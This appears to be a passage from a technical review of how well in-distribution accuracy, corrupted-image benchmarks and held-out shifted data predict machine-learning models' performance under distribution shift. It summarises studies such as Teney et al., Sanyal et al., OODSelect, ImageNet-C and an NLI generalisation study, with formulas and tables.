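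If $\alpha = 0.5$ in training, the best linear prediction is $0.2x + 0.8z$, and its mean squared error is $0.04 + 0.64\alpha^2$. On ID data this error is 0.2, compared with 1 for a model that uses only $x$. If $\alpha$ rises to 2 under the shift, the error becomes 2.6 while the model without $z$ stays at 1, so the ID ranking reverses. If $\alpha$ rises only to 1, the error is 0.68, and the model that uses $z$ is still better. Using $z$ does harm only when $\alpha$ exceeds about 1.22. ID accuracy can therefore still rank the models correctly when a feature becomes less reliable, provided that the shift is mild.

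Teney and colleagues looked for such reversals on Camelyon17. Their ordinary models, with retrained last layers, covered only a narrow range of ID accuracy. They therefore trained 24 versions of the last layer at once, with an added penalty whenever two versions responded to the same features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla g_i(x)\cdot\nabla g_j(x)$$

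The gradient $\nabla g_i(x)$ describes how version $i$'s strongest output changes with each feature it receives. The resulting models covered a much wider range of accuracies. In several plots, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy, peaked and then fell. A developer who kept the model with the best ID accuracy would choose one past the peak.

Teney et al.'s objection to Wenzel et al.'s choice of models also applies to studies that keep only the models with the best in-distribution accuracy. These studies plot such a narrow range of in-distribution accuracy that they could not show out-of-distribution accuracy falling as in-distribution accuracy rises.

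Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations between ID and OOD accuracy in models trained without a diversity penalty. These results help answer the objection that hardly anybody trains with such a penalty, so a developer can learn little from a pool full of those models about the ones actually on offer. The further experiments used standard training methods with ten random seeds each and recorded accuracy after every pass through the data. Inverse correlations appeared to some extent on four of five additional datasets. On two of them, the Waterbirds images and a set of research papers whose content changes over the years, the best stopping point for ID accuracy was clearly not the best for OOD accuracy. Waterbirds is artificial, since its makers pasted birds onto backgrounds that usually match the species, but the research papers are real data.

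Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common such cases are. They also note that methods using extra knowledge about Camelyon17 exceed both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in their experiments. The trade-off therefore applies to the networks and training methods they used and is not necessarily inherent to the task.

### Memorised label errors

Wrong labels in the training data can also make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, studied models that fit every training label, including the wrong ones. A model cannot fit a wrong label using the features that truly identify a class, so it memorises the label using nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. The weights on these features do little damage on ID data, but a shift that changes the features can flip many predictions.

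Suppose a classifier puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 nuisance features and gives an image a score of 1, where any score above 0 is correct. If the shift moves every nuisance feature by 0.2 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 2$, to −1, and the classifier gets the image wrong. If the shift instead moved each feature up or down at random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the score would typically change by only about 0.2.

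Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers. Under their conditions, the probability that the shift flips a correct positive prediction is at least $1 - e^{-\Gamma}$, with

$$\Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

where $k$ is the number of nuisance features in use, $\tau$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights, and $C$ is the highest score the classifier gives. Here $\gamma$ measures how strongly the average shift points against the weights, and $\sigma$ limits the random variation around that average. The bound applies when $C$ is no greater than $\tau\gamma k$. With the other quantities fixed, $\Gamma$ grows with $k$, so a classifier that relies on more nuisance features is more fragile.

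The theorem is compatible with Miller and colleagues' derivation because the derivation assumes that the shift's direction is random and nearly at right angles to the weights, while the theorem assumes that the shift opposes them. Sanyal and colleagues varied the angle in a simulation with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features. With noisy labels, ID and OOD accuracy were inversely related when the shift was within about 45 degrees of the direction opposite the weights, and the relationship became positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. Without label noise, the relationship was positive at every angle.

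In these simulations, larger training sets with the same rate of wrong labels raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because they contained more wrong labels, which the classifier memorised using more nuisance features.

The experiments on images gave the same result. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 models on a version of FMoW in which the region of the world was a clue to the label, and they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among models that fitted all the training labels, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy when the labels were clean and, less steadily, when early stopping, stronger regularisation or narrower layers kept models from fitting all the noisy labels. Half is a very high rate of corruption, so the result is stronger evidence that the mechanism can operate in large image models than that it is a risk for an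 ordinary, carefully labelled dataset. OOD accuracy can also fall as ID accuracy rises without label noise, as the two-feature example shows.

### What an average can hide

A rising line for a whole test set may conceal a falling one for part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, devised a method called OODSelect to find such parts. It starts from a table $Z$ with a row for each model and a column for each OOD example, where $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ classifies example $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise. The method then looks for a selection $s$ of $S$ examples that makes the correlation with ID accuracy as low as possible:

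$$\min_s\ \text{corr}\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}),\ \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{Zs}{\lVert s\rVert_1}\right)\right) + \lambda\,(S - \lVert s\rVert_1)^2$$

Trying every selection would take far too long, so the method lets each entry of $s$ lie between 0 and 1 and adjusts the entries gradually. The second term keeps their total close to $S$. An example that the weaker models tend to get right and the stronger models tend to get wrong lowers the correlation, so the method gives it more weight.

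Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an image showed any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 images from another source. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 across all these images. On a chosen subset of 55,000, it was −0.60 in their main plot but −0.46 in their detailed results. With 50,000 images, it was −0.83. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another.

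On Terra Incognita, the camera-trap dataset, the correlation was 0.89 for all the images from the test location and −0.77 for a subset of 1,000. The reversal was weaker by rank correlation, which was −0.22 on the same 1,000 images, with a standard error of 0.18. The next table gives both kinds of correlation for each dataset, using the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues count as reversed.

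| Dataset | All examples | Ordinary | Rank | Subset | Ordinary | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
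| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions. That holds for the X-rays and the online comments, but on PACS and at hospital 5 the rank correlation stays positive on the chosen subset. A few models with extreme scores probably cause the reversals in those two cases.

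Most of the X-rays can show a falling trend even when the whole set shows a rising one. Suppose a better model loses one percentage point of accuracy on 77% of the images and gains ten points on the other 23%. Its overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points. A correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls across models, so even a value near −1 may correspond to a small loss.

A method designed to find a negative correlation may find one that holds only for the models it was given, so Salaudeen and colleagues divided the models. They used 60% to choose the examples, 20% to tune the method and the remaining 20% to calculate the published correlations. A subset of examples that reflected only chance features of one group of models should not reverse the correlation in another. Because the groups contained related architectures, the researchers also repeated the test with entire families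 kept apart, such as ResNets in one group and vision transformers in the other. On the X-rays, the reversal became weaker but remained.

They also compared the subsets chosen by OODSelect with random subsets and with the examples that models most often misclassified. Random subsets of any substantial size kept the positive correlation, so the reversal did not come from using fewer examples. The most misclassified examples usually gave a correlation near zero, partly because almost every model failed on them. At Hospital 5, however, the 2,500 most misclassified images had a rank correlation of −0.74, while the OODSelect subset of the same size had one of 0.26, so difficulty and reversal are hard to separate there.

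These checks make chance an unlikely explanation for the strongest cases, but they do not show that a spurious feature is responsible. Wrong labels in the test set could have a similar effect, because a better model would more often give the true answer and be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, without training them on the ID data. On the chosen subsets, models with better ID accuracy generally did better, with correlations of at least 0.62. If wrong labels had caused the original reversal, it should have appeared here too. The result fits the idea that models learn the misleading features from the ID training data, although Salaudeen and colleagues warn that the vision-language models may already have seen these public datasets.

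It is mostly unclear what the chosen examples have in common. Among the X-rays, a category of pleural conditions appeared in 68% of the subset, modestly more than the 61% in the full set. AI-generated descriptions for the photographic datasets were inconsistent.

For a developer who wants the highest average accuracy on a target like the full set of X-rays, ID accuracy is still a good guide, with a rank correlation of 0.84. It becomes unreliable if the patients at a new hospital resemble the chosen subset more than the full set, or if poor results on that subset matter in themselves. The developer could not identify the subset in advance, because OODSelect needs the OOD labels and the predictions of hundreds of models. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the conference abstract that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of aggregation. Their evidence supports this wording better than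 the "often" in another version.

### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut intact

A benchmark may also lack any shift that would expose a spurious feature. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. Testing it on cows in another country won't reveal this if those cows also stand on grass. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most leading benchmarks have this defect, and that a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is a sign of it.

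*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, states the condition in words. The spurious relationship must reverse on the OOD data, or its signal must become sufficiently weak compared with the noise. The two-feature example above illustrates the second possibility. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1 weakens the spurious feature, but models that use it still do better than models that don't, so a benchmark with that shift would favour them. If $\alpha$ were raised to 2, models that use the feature would do worse.

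*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) illustrates the reversal with coloured digits in three domains, where the correlation between colour and label is +90%, +80% or −90%. Standard methods had high accuracy on the first two domains and low accuracy on the third. Adding a domain at +70% still left a large gap between the worst result and the typical one. Adding one at −80% made the gap much smaller, because the models could then learn from a domain where colour was negatively correlated with the label, as in the worst case.

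If the condition is right, a benchmark on which out-of-distribution accuracy rises with ordinary test accuracy is a poor test of methods designed to remove spurious features. Ordinary test accuracy may still be a useful predictor in practice. For example, if most of the cows a model will see are surrounded by grass, relying on the grass will usually help. The rising trend on existing benchmarks is evidence about similar shifts, but it cannot establish how often a deployed model will encounter a reversal.

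### ImageNet accuracy and images from outside the web

Developers often choose a pretrained model by its ImageNet accuracy, which Wenzel and colleagues found useful even after accounting for ID accuracy. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested whether models with higher ImageNet accuracy also do better on other datasets. They took 19 architectures with ImageNet accuracies from about 57% to 83%, fine-tuned them on six datasets that were not scraped from the web, and tested each model on other data from the same dataset. This measures transfer to a new task with training data for that task, not accuracy after a shift. For example, the camera-trap test images came only from the training locations.

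Across all 19 models, higher ImageNet accuracy appeared to go with better results. But the relationship was weak among models with accuracy above 70%, which include most models a developer would now consider.

| Dataset | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per 10 points of ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Eye photographs, diabetic damage | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Protein microscopy | 0.26 | 2.9 |
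| Skin lesions | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite land use) | 0.05 | 0.0 |

The gains are in points on a scale of 0 to 100, though the datasets use different metrics. Each of the six correlations is based on at most 18 models, so none differs clearly from zero, but a moderate relationship is also possible. Restricting the pool to good models lowers a correlation in any case, because it leaves less variation to explain.

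Every model with more than 60% ImageNet accuracy scored above 98.5% on EuroSAT, which left little room for improvement. This does not explain the result for the eye photographs, because Fang and colleagues raised their models' scores there by at least 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians. They did so by using larger images, more varied training images and extra data. Switching to a newer architecture had helped much less.

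Earlier work on 12 datasets found that ImageNet accuracy strongly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning, but all 12 came from the web, like ImageNet. Fang and colleagues reproduced the strong correlation on CIFAR-10 with their own training procedure, so the procedure probably didn't cause the difference. Their six datasets were also further from ImageNet than the earlier 12, by a standard measure of the distance between sets of images.

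They then tried predicting each model's accuracy on one dataset from its average accuracy on the other five. For the camera traps, eye photographs, protein images and cassava leaves, this average had a higher rank correlation with accuracy than ImageNet accuracy did. It also added significant information to ImageNet accuracy on every dataset except EuroSAT.

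## Corrupted images as a substitute for natural shift

A developer can make a shifted test set from ordinary test images by blurring them or adding artificial fog. The labels remain valid because these changes don't alter which animal is in the image, so nobody has to visit a new site or identify more animals. If accuracy on such images predicted accuracy under natural shift, developers could avoid much of the work of collecting real shifted data.

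### How a corruption test works

Most corruption tests follow ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They altered the ImageNet validation images with 15 algorithms: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather and lighting effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each has five severity levels, which makes 75 altered copies of the validation set. Anyone can download the images and test a model on the same pictures.

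Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scale each one by the errors of AlexNet, an older network. If $E_{s,c}^f$ is the error of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet scores 100%, and lower is better.

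This score partly reflects accuracy on clean images. Suppose AlexNet's error rises from 45% on clean images to an average of 70% in fog, and a newer model's rises from 25% to 50%. The newer model has a corruption error of 50/70, or about 71%, although fog raised both models' error by 25 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing and would give 100% here. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105%, so by this measure corruption increases its error slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that better accuracy on clean images explains most of the improvement in corruption scores from AlexNet to ResNet.

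A corruption test also gives the experimenter unusual control. The clean and corrupted sets contain the same photographs, so any drop in accuracy must come from the corruption.

### A high correlation with no new information

Corrupted accuracy can correlate strongly with accuracy on a natural shift merely because both rise with ID accuracy. Suppose that a model's corrupted accuracy is $c = x + u$ and its target accuracy is $y = x + v$, where $x$ is its ID accuracy and $u$ and $v$ are unrelated to $x$ and to each other. If $u$ and $v$ have the same variance $\sigma^2$, then

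$$\text{corr}(c, y) = \frac{\text{Var}(x)}{\text{Var}(x) + \sigma^2}$$

When $\sigma$ is 3 points, the correlation between $c$ and $y$ is 0.92 in a varied candidate pool, where ID accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points. It is 0.5 in a pool of similar models, where ID accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points. In both pools, $c$ adds no information about $y$ once $x$ is known. This fits the drop from 0.44 to 0.01 that Wenzel and colleagues found after adjusting for ID error.

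One study reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on colour corruptions, such as altered brightness, and robustness to small changes between video frames. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues controlled for ordinary accuracy and found correlations between about 0.1 and 0.5 on their own video tests. Controlling for accuracy may not account for the whole difference, because people had also checked and cleaned the videos in the later tests.

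### Corruptions against seven natural shifts

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. For each model, they calculated effective robustness, the accuracy above what ID accuracy predicts, on corrupted images and on seven natural shifts. They then correlated the two, leaving out the standard models they had used to fit the prediction line. The table gives the results for the average of all corruptions and for four individual ones.

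| Natural shift | All corruptions | Brightness | Gaussian blur | JPEG | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, a repeat of the original test set | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| ObjectNet, objects in varied scenes | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single video frames | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| YTBB-Robust, single video frames | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.03 |
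| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst of neighbouring frames | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.80 | −0.64 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst of neighbouring frames | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.65 | −0.60 |
| ImageNet-A, images that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Taori and colleagues describe the overall relationship as weak at most. That is accurate for ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but the correlations on video are moderate. The worst-frame results probably reflect the models trained to resist adversarial attacks. These models' predictions are unusually stable from frame to frame, but they perform poorly under corruptions such as lowered contrast, which would explain the negative correlations for fog. A developer would gain little by choosing these models, because adversarial training lowered the worst-frame accuracy of ResNet-50 models on ImageNet-Vid-Robust by an average of 8.5 points.

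No single corruption predicts every shift well, and if a developer picked the one with the highest correlation after seeing the results, that correlation would be partly due to chance. The results also depend on the software used to corrupt the images. The brightness column uses the finished ImageNet-C images, which have light JPEG compression. When Taori and colleagues brightened the images with their own code, the correlation with ObjectNet fell from 0.48 to 0.11.

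The gap between the two kinds of robustness is easier to see in individual models. DeepAugment, in the table below, creates training images by passing photographs through an image-processing network while disturbing the network's calculations. AugMix combines simple operations, such as shifting an image or reducing its range of colours.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corruptions (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (points) |
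|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 42.1 | −0.4 |
| ResNet-50 trained on four of the corruptions | 72.7 | 51.8 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.1 |
| ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2 | 47.3 | 2.1 |

The two augmented versions of ResNet-50 are much more accurate on corrupted images than the ordinary one, but almost no better on ImageNet-V2 than their in-distribution accuracy predicts. The ResNet-152 has the highest effective robustness of the four, although it scores lower on corrupted images than either augmented model. Training on more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not work for every model.

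### Methods that help with both

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the idea that gains on artificial corruptions do not transfer. They collected 1,000 photographs with real blur and 30,000 artistic renditions of ImageNet objects (ImageNet-R), such as paintings, toys and embroidery. They also trained models to recognise types of shop in North American street photographs and tested them on photographs from France. The table gives error rates in per cent, except for mCE, which is relative to AlexNet.

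| Change to ResNet-50 training | ImageNet-C (mCE) | Real blur | ImageNet-R | Shops in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 68.3 | 56.9 | 62.1 | 57.4 |
| Images redrawn in artistic styles | 69.3 | 56.7 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 54.4 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 51.7 | 53.2 | not tested |

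Every change that lowered the corruption score (mCE) also lowered error on real blur and on renditions (ImageNet-R). Hendrycks and colleagues give results for ten models, including a larger network and one with more pretraining. Calculated from their figures, the rank correlation of error on real blur is about 0.94 with error on artificial blur and 0.47 with ordinary ImageNet error. The correlation of ImageNet-R error is about 0.80 with mCE and only 0.06 with ordinary error on the same 200 classes. Ten models are too few for precise estimates, and nearly all are variants of one network with similar ordinary accuracy. Even so, the corruption test evidently provided information about these two shifts that ID accuracy did not.

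Performance on corrupted images was much less useful for predicting error on the French shops. Of the five methods tested there, DeepAugment had the lowest mean corruption error (mCE) but the second-highest error on the shops, though no method made much difference. On a clothing dataset with changes in viewpoint, zoom and occlusion, models mostly improved under the shift only when they also improved on ordinary test images.

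Taori and colleagues later added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their tests. The correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNet-R was 0.35 for all the non-standard models and 0.76 for a subset that excluded adversarially trained models and those with extra training data. The ResNet-50 with both augmentations had about 10 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, but DeepAugment provided none on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet. The two groups therefore largely agree on the measurements. Hendrycks and colleagues call their results a "resounding validation" of artificial benchmarks, but their evidence supports this only for shifts in texture and image quality.

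The difference is understandable, because a corruption changes the pixels but not the contents of the scene. Fog over a camera-trap photograph makes both the coyote and the trees harder to see, but it doesn't put the coyote in front of different trees. A model that relies on the trees can still benefit from them on every corrupted copy. The choice of corruptions also leaves gaps. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that ImageNet-C includes seven kinds of noise and blur but no occlusions, translations or rotations. Occlusion is common in camera-trap photographs, where a bush may hide half the animal.

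### Training on something close to the test

Developers can inflate a corruption score by training a model on the corruptions in the test. The score then measures how well the model handles familiar distortions, and is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. Taori and colleagues found that training on one corruption generally gave little protection against others. One of their models, trained on images with altered colour saturation, lost 1% accuracy when the saturation changed, compared with 12% for an ordinary model. Between neighbouring video frames, it lost 18% and the ordinary model lost 19%.

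Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on ImageNet-C's corruptions for this reason and supply four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. But keeping the lists separate does not remove the problem. Training on speckle noise, which is not among the 15 test corruptions, cut ResNet-50's corruption error on Gaussian noise from 80% to 51%, with similar gains on the other two kinds of noise. Its error on fog and zoom blur did not change. Overall, mCE fell from 76.7% to 68.3%, and the three noise tests account for nearly three-quarters of that improvement.

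The same caution applies to DeepAugment and AugMix. Hendrycks and colleagues say that neither uses ImageNet-C's corruptions, but both can still teach a model to ignore similar changes in texture. The gains on real blur and renditions show that these augmentations did more than fit the benchmark, but the corruption test is still likely to favour an augmented model over an ordinary one.

### Where corruption tests are useful

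Corruption tests are most justified when deployment will bring similar corruptions. Two works from 2025 compared artificial corruptions with ACDC, a dataset of street scenes photographed at night and in fog, rain and snow. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports a very strong correlation between models' average performance on artificial corruptions and their performance on ACDC, and an even stronger one when each model's worst corruption replaces the average. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also found a strong correlation for artificial snow alone. Both works conclude that researchers need not photograph such conditions. The correlations are between the scores themselves, so they may be strong partly because some models are better at everything. They also concern weather and lighting, which corruption tests match much more closely than they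 match the change to a new hospital or camera site.

Corrupted images also help in checking calibration, which carried over from ID to OOD data less well than any other metric Wenzel and colleagues measured. Calibration on corrupted images predicted OOD calibration clearly better than ID calibration did, though real held-out data were better still. Corrupted images may help because they cause more mistakes, which exposes models whose confidence stays high as their accuracy falls.

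Wenzel and colleagues also saw an advantage for corruption scores when models moved from artificial images to real ones, but this finding is more tentative. The advantage may arise because clip art and sketches lack the noise and fine texture of photographs. The comparison covers only 12 dataset pairs in each direction. It also uses raw correlations, which do not show how much corruption scores improve predictions already based on ID accuracy.

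### Generated images and newer predictors

Image generators could make more realistic shifts than blur or noise, and Wenzel and colleagues recommended further research on this. *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses generated images in which a shift grows gradually while the layout of the picture changes as little as possible. In its experiments, the ranking of models can change with the strength of the shift, and it also changed across seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption. The model with the best average over severities may therefore not be the best at the severity a developer will face.

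In another of its experiments, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on an equal mixture of generated and ImageNet images improved accuracy on a real shifted dataset, with no significant loss on ImageNet. This is evidence that generated images can be useful for training, but it does not establish that accuracy on generated images ranks models in the same order as accuracy on a natural shift. A model trained on generated images would also need a different test.

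Some methods try to predict a model's accuracy on a target dataset from unlabelled target images. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,444 models and 29 OOD datasets. Nine of the ten had a rank correlation above 0.7 with true accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but none did on iWildCam or Terra Incognita, the two camera-trap datasets. One method, which uses the agreement between models' predictions, scored 0.99 on the corrupted images, 0.51 on iWildCam and −0.64 on the tissue slides of Camelyon17. However, nine methods also succeeded on NICO++, a dataset of real photographs with changing backgrounds. Yu and colleagues did not test accuracy on corrupted images as a predictor, but their results give developers a reason to distrust prediction methods tested only on such images.

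This 2025 work does not overturn the earlier finding that accuracy on corrupted images adds little to in-distribution accuracy as a predictor of performance under natural shifts in general. It does strengthen the case for corruption tests when the expected change is in weather or lighting. A developer moving to new camera sites still needs photographs from other real sites.

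## The argument for held-out shifted data, and its limits

Wenzel and colleagues advise anyone worried about distribution shift to keep a validation set of shifted data. An ecologist could do this by labelling photographs from several camera sites, leaving them out of training and choosing the model that does best on them. This will work better than choosing by ID accuracy only if four premises hold:

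1. Models' accuracies under different shifts have something in common that ID accuracy misses.
2. The held-out shifts and the target shift both depend on it.
3. The models under comparison differ in this respect about as much as the models in the original study did.
4. Nobody has already used the held-out data to choose between models.

A simple model makes these requirements more exact. Let $e_k(m)$ be the residual of model $m$ on shift $k$, meaning its accuracy there minus the accuracy that its ID accuracy predicts. Suppose that

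$$e_k(m) = \lambda_k\,s(m) + u_k(m)$$

where $s(m)$ is the model's general robustness to shift, $\lambda_k$ is the weight of that robustness under shift $k$, and $u_k(m)$ is peculiar to that shift. Across the candidate pool, $s$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma_s$ and each $u_k$ has one of $\sigma_u$, and all of them are unrelated. The correlation between the residuals on a held-out shift $h$ and the target $T$ is then

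$$\rho_{hT} = \frac{\lambda_h\lambda_T\,\sigma_s^2}{\sqrt{(\lambda_h^2\sigma_s^2+\sigma_u^2)(\lambda_T^2\sigma_s^2+\sigma_u^2)}}$$

If both weights are 1, $\sigma_s$ is 4 points and $\sigma_u$ is 3 points, the correlation is 16/25, or 0.64. It falls to zero if the held-out shift does not involve general robustness ($\lambda_h = 0$), and to 0.1 if the models are so alike that $\sigma_s$ is only 1 point. With normally distributed values, a model that beats expectations by 5 points on the held-out data should beat them on the target by 3.2 points when $\sigma_s$ is 4 points, but by only 0.5 points when $\sigma_s$ is 1 point, because the rest of its lead is specific to the held-out data.

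### Evidence for a shared component

The most direct evidence comes from Wenzel and colleagues' adjusted scores, in which held-out error predicted part of the target error that ID error did not explain. Their separate OOD factor is weaker evidence than it seems, because they averaged each metric over all the OOD datasets in a task before looking for factors. The analysis therefore could not show whether models that did well on sketches also did well on cartoons. The OOD factor might have appeared simply because error, log-likelihood and adversarial error on the same images tend to be correlated.

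*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) supports the claim that ID accuracy misses some differences between models. In its experiments on computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed had the same ID performance but different results on stress tests, which probe a model's behaviour under conditions that matter in practice. However, a seed that helps on one stress test could hurt on another, so an advantage on one shift need not carry over to others.

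Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested for sharing directly, using language models. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another. They left out the "neutral" pairs, where the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of OPT and three sizes of OLMo2, two families of openly available language models. The training examples came from either SNLI, whose sentences derive from image captions, or MNLI, which covers ten genres of written and spoken English. Each run used 128, 64 or 32 examples and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. They saved checkpoints throughout each run and tested each one on one ID and seven OOD datasets. The next table gives the accuracies of the largest model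 in each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs, at the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy.

| Test set | OPT 30B (%) | OLMo2 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail, science exam questions | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE, general inference | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS, cases where simple word-matching rules fail | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI, examples written to fool earlier models | 53.0 | 65.4 |
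| WNLI, working out what a pronoun refers to | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS, pairs with similar words in a different order | 49.7 | 69.6 |

The OPT models that scored 86.0% on MNLI scored 49.7% on PAWS, no better than guessing. A developer with only MNLI as held-out data would have had no warning of this and would have seen little difference between the two models in the table.

Boglioni and colleagues then asked whether checkpoints that did unusually well on one OOD test set also did unusually well on another. A plain correlation would mostly reflect the fact that accuracy rises everywhere as training proceeds, so they used a partial correlation, which first removes the effect of ID accuracy. For each OOD set $d$, they fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts accuracy on $d$ from ID accuracy. They subtracted the prediction from the actual accuracy at each checkpoint $t$ and correlated what remained:

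$$e^d_t = \text{acc}^d_t - f^d(\text{acc}^{\text{ID}}_t), \qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2})$$

For example, if a checkpoint's ID accuracy predicts 80% on MNLI and 55% on PAWS, and it scores 83% and 52%, the residuals are +3 and −3 points. If the residuals repeatedly have opposite signs during a run, the partial correlation between MNLI and PAWS is negative for that run. Unlike Wenzel and colleagues' adjustment, partial correlation removes the effect of ID accuracy from both measurements.

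The partial correlations had no consistent sign. Some pairs of test sets had a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not become stronger in larger models, and it made little difference whether $f^d$ was a straight line or a flexible curve. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that the relationship between two test sets also depends on the model and its training data.

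This is good evidence against a large, stable shared component within a fine-tuning run, but weaker evidence that the relationship truly reverses from one model to another. Successive checkpoints are very similar, so three runs provide far fewer independent observations than checkpoints, and strong positive or negative correlations can arise by chance. The OPT models also scored close to 50% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, so their residuals there may have been mostly noise.

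### Many architectures versus checkpoints of one run

The two studies can both be right because they compared different kinds of models. Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned nine architectures with different pretraining, using a variety of settings. If general robustness depends mainly on architecture and pretraining, it varies a lot across these models and produces a positive correlation between shifts. Within one fine-tuning run, architecture and pretraining are fixed, so $\sigma_s$ in the formula above would be close to zero, leaving mostly fluctuations specific to each test set.

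In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned seven pretrained image models on three of the domains in PACS and tested them on the fourth, art paintings, with three random seeds each. Average accuracy ranged from 82.8% for a ResNet-50 to 93.5% for a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 1.3 points. Some of the gap between architectures reflects ID accuracy, but a held-out test clearly has much larger differences to detect between these models than between two runs of the same one.

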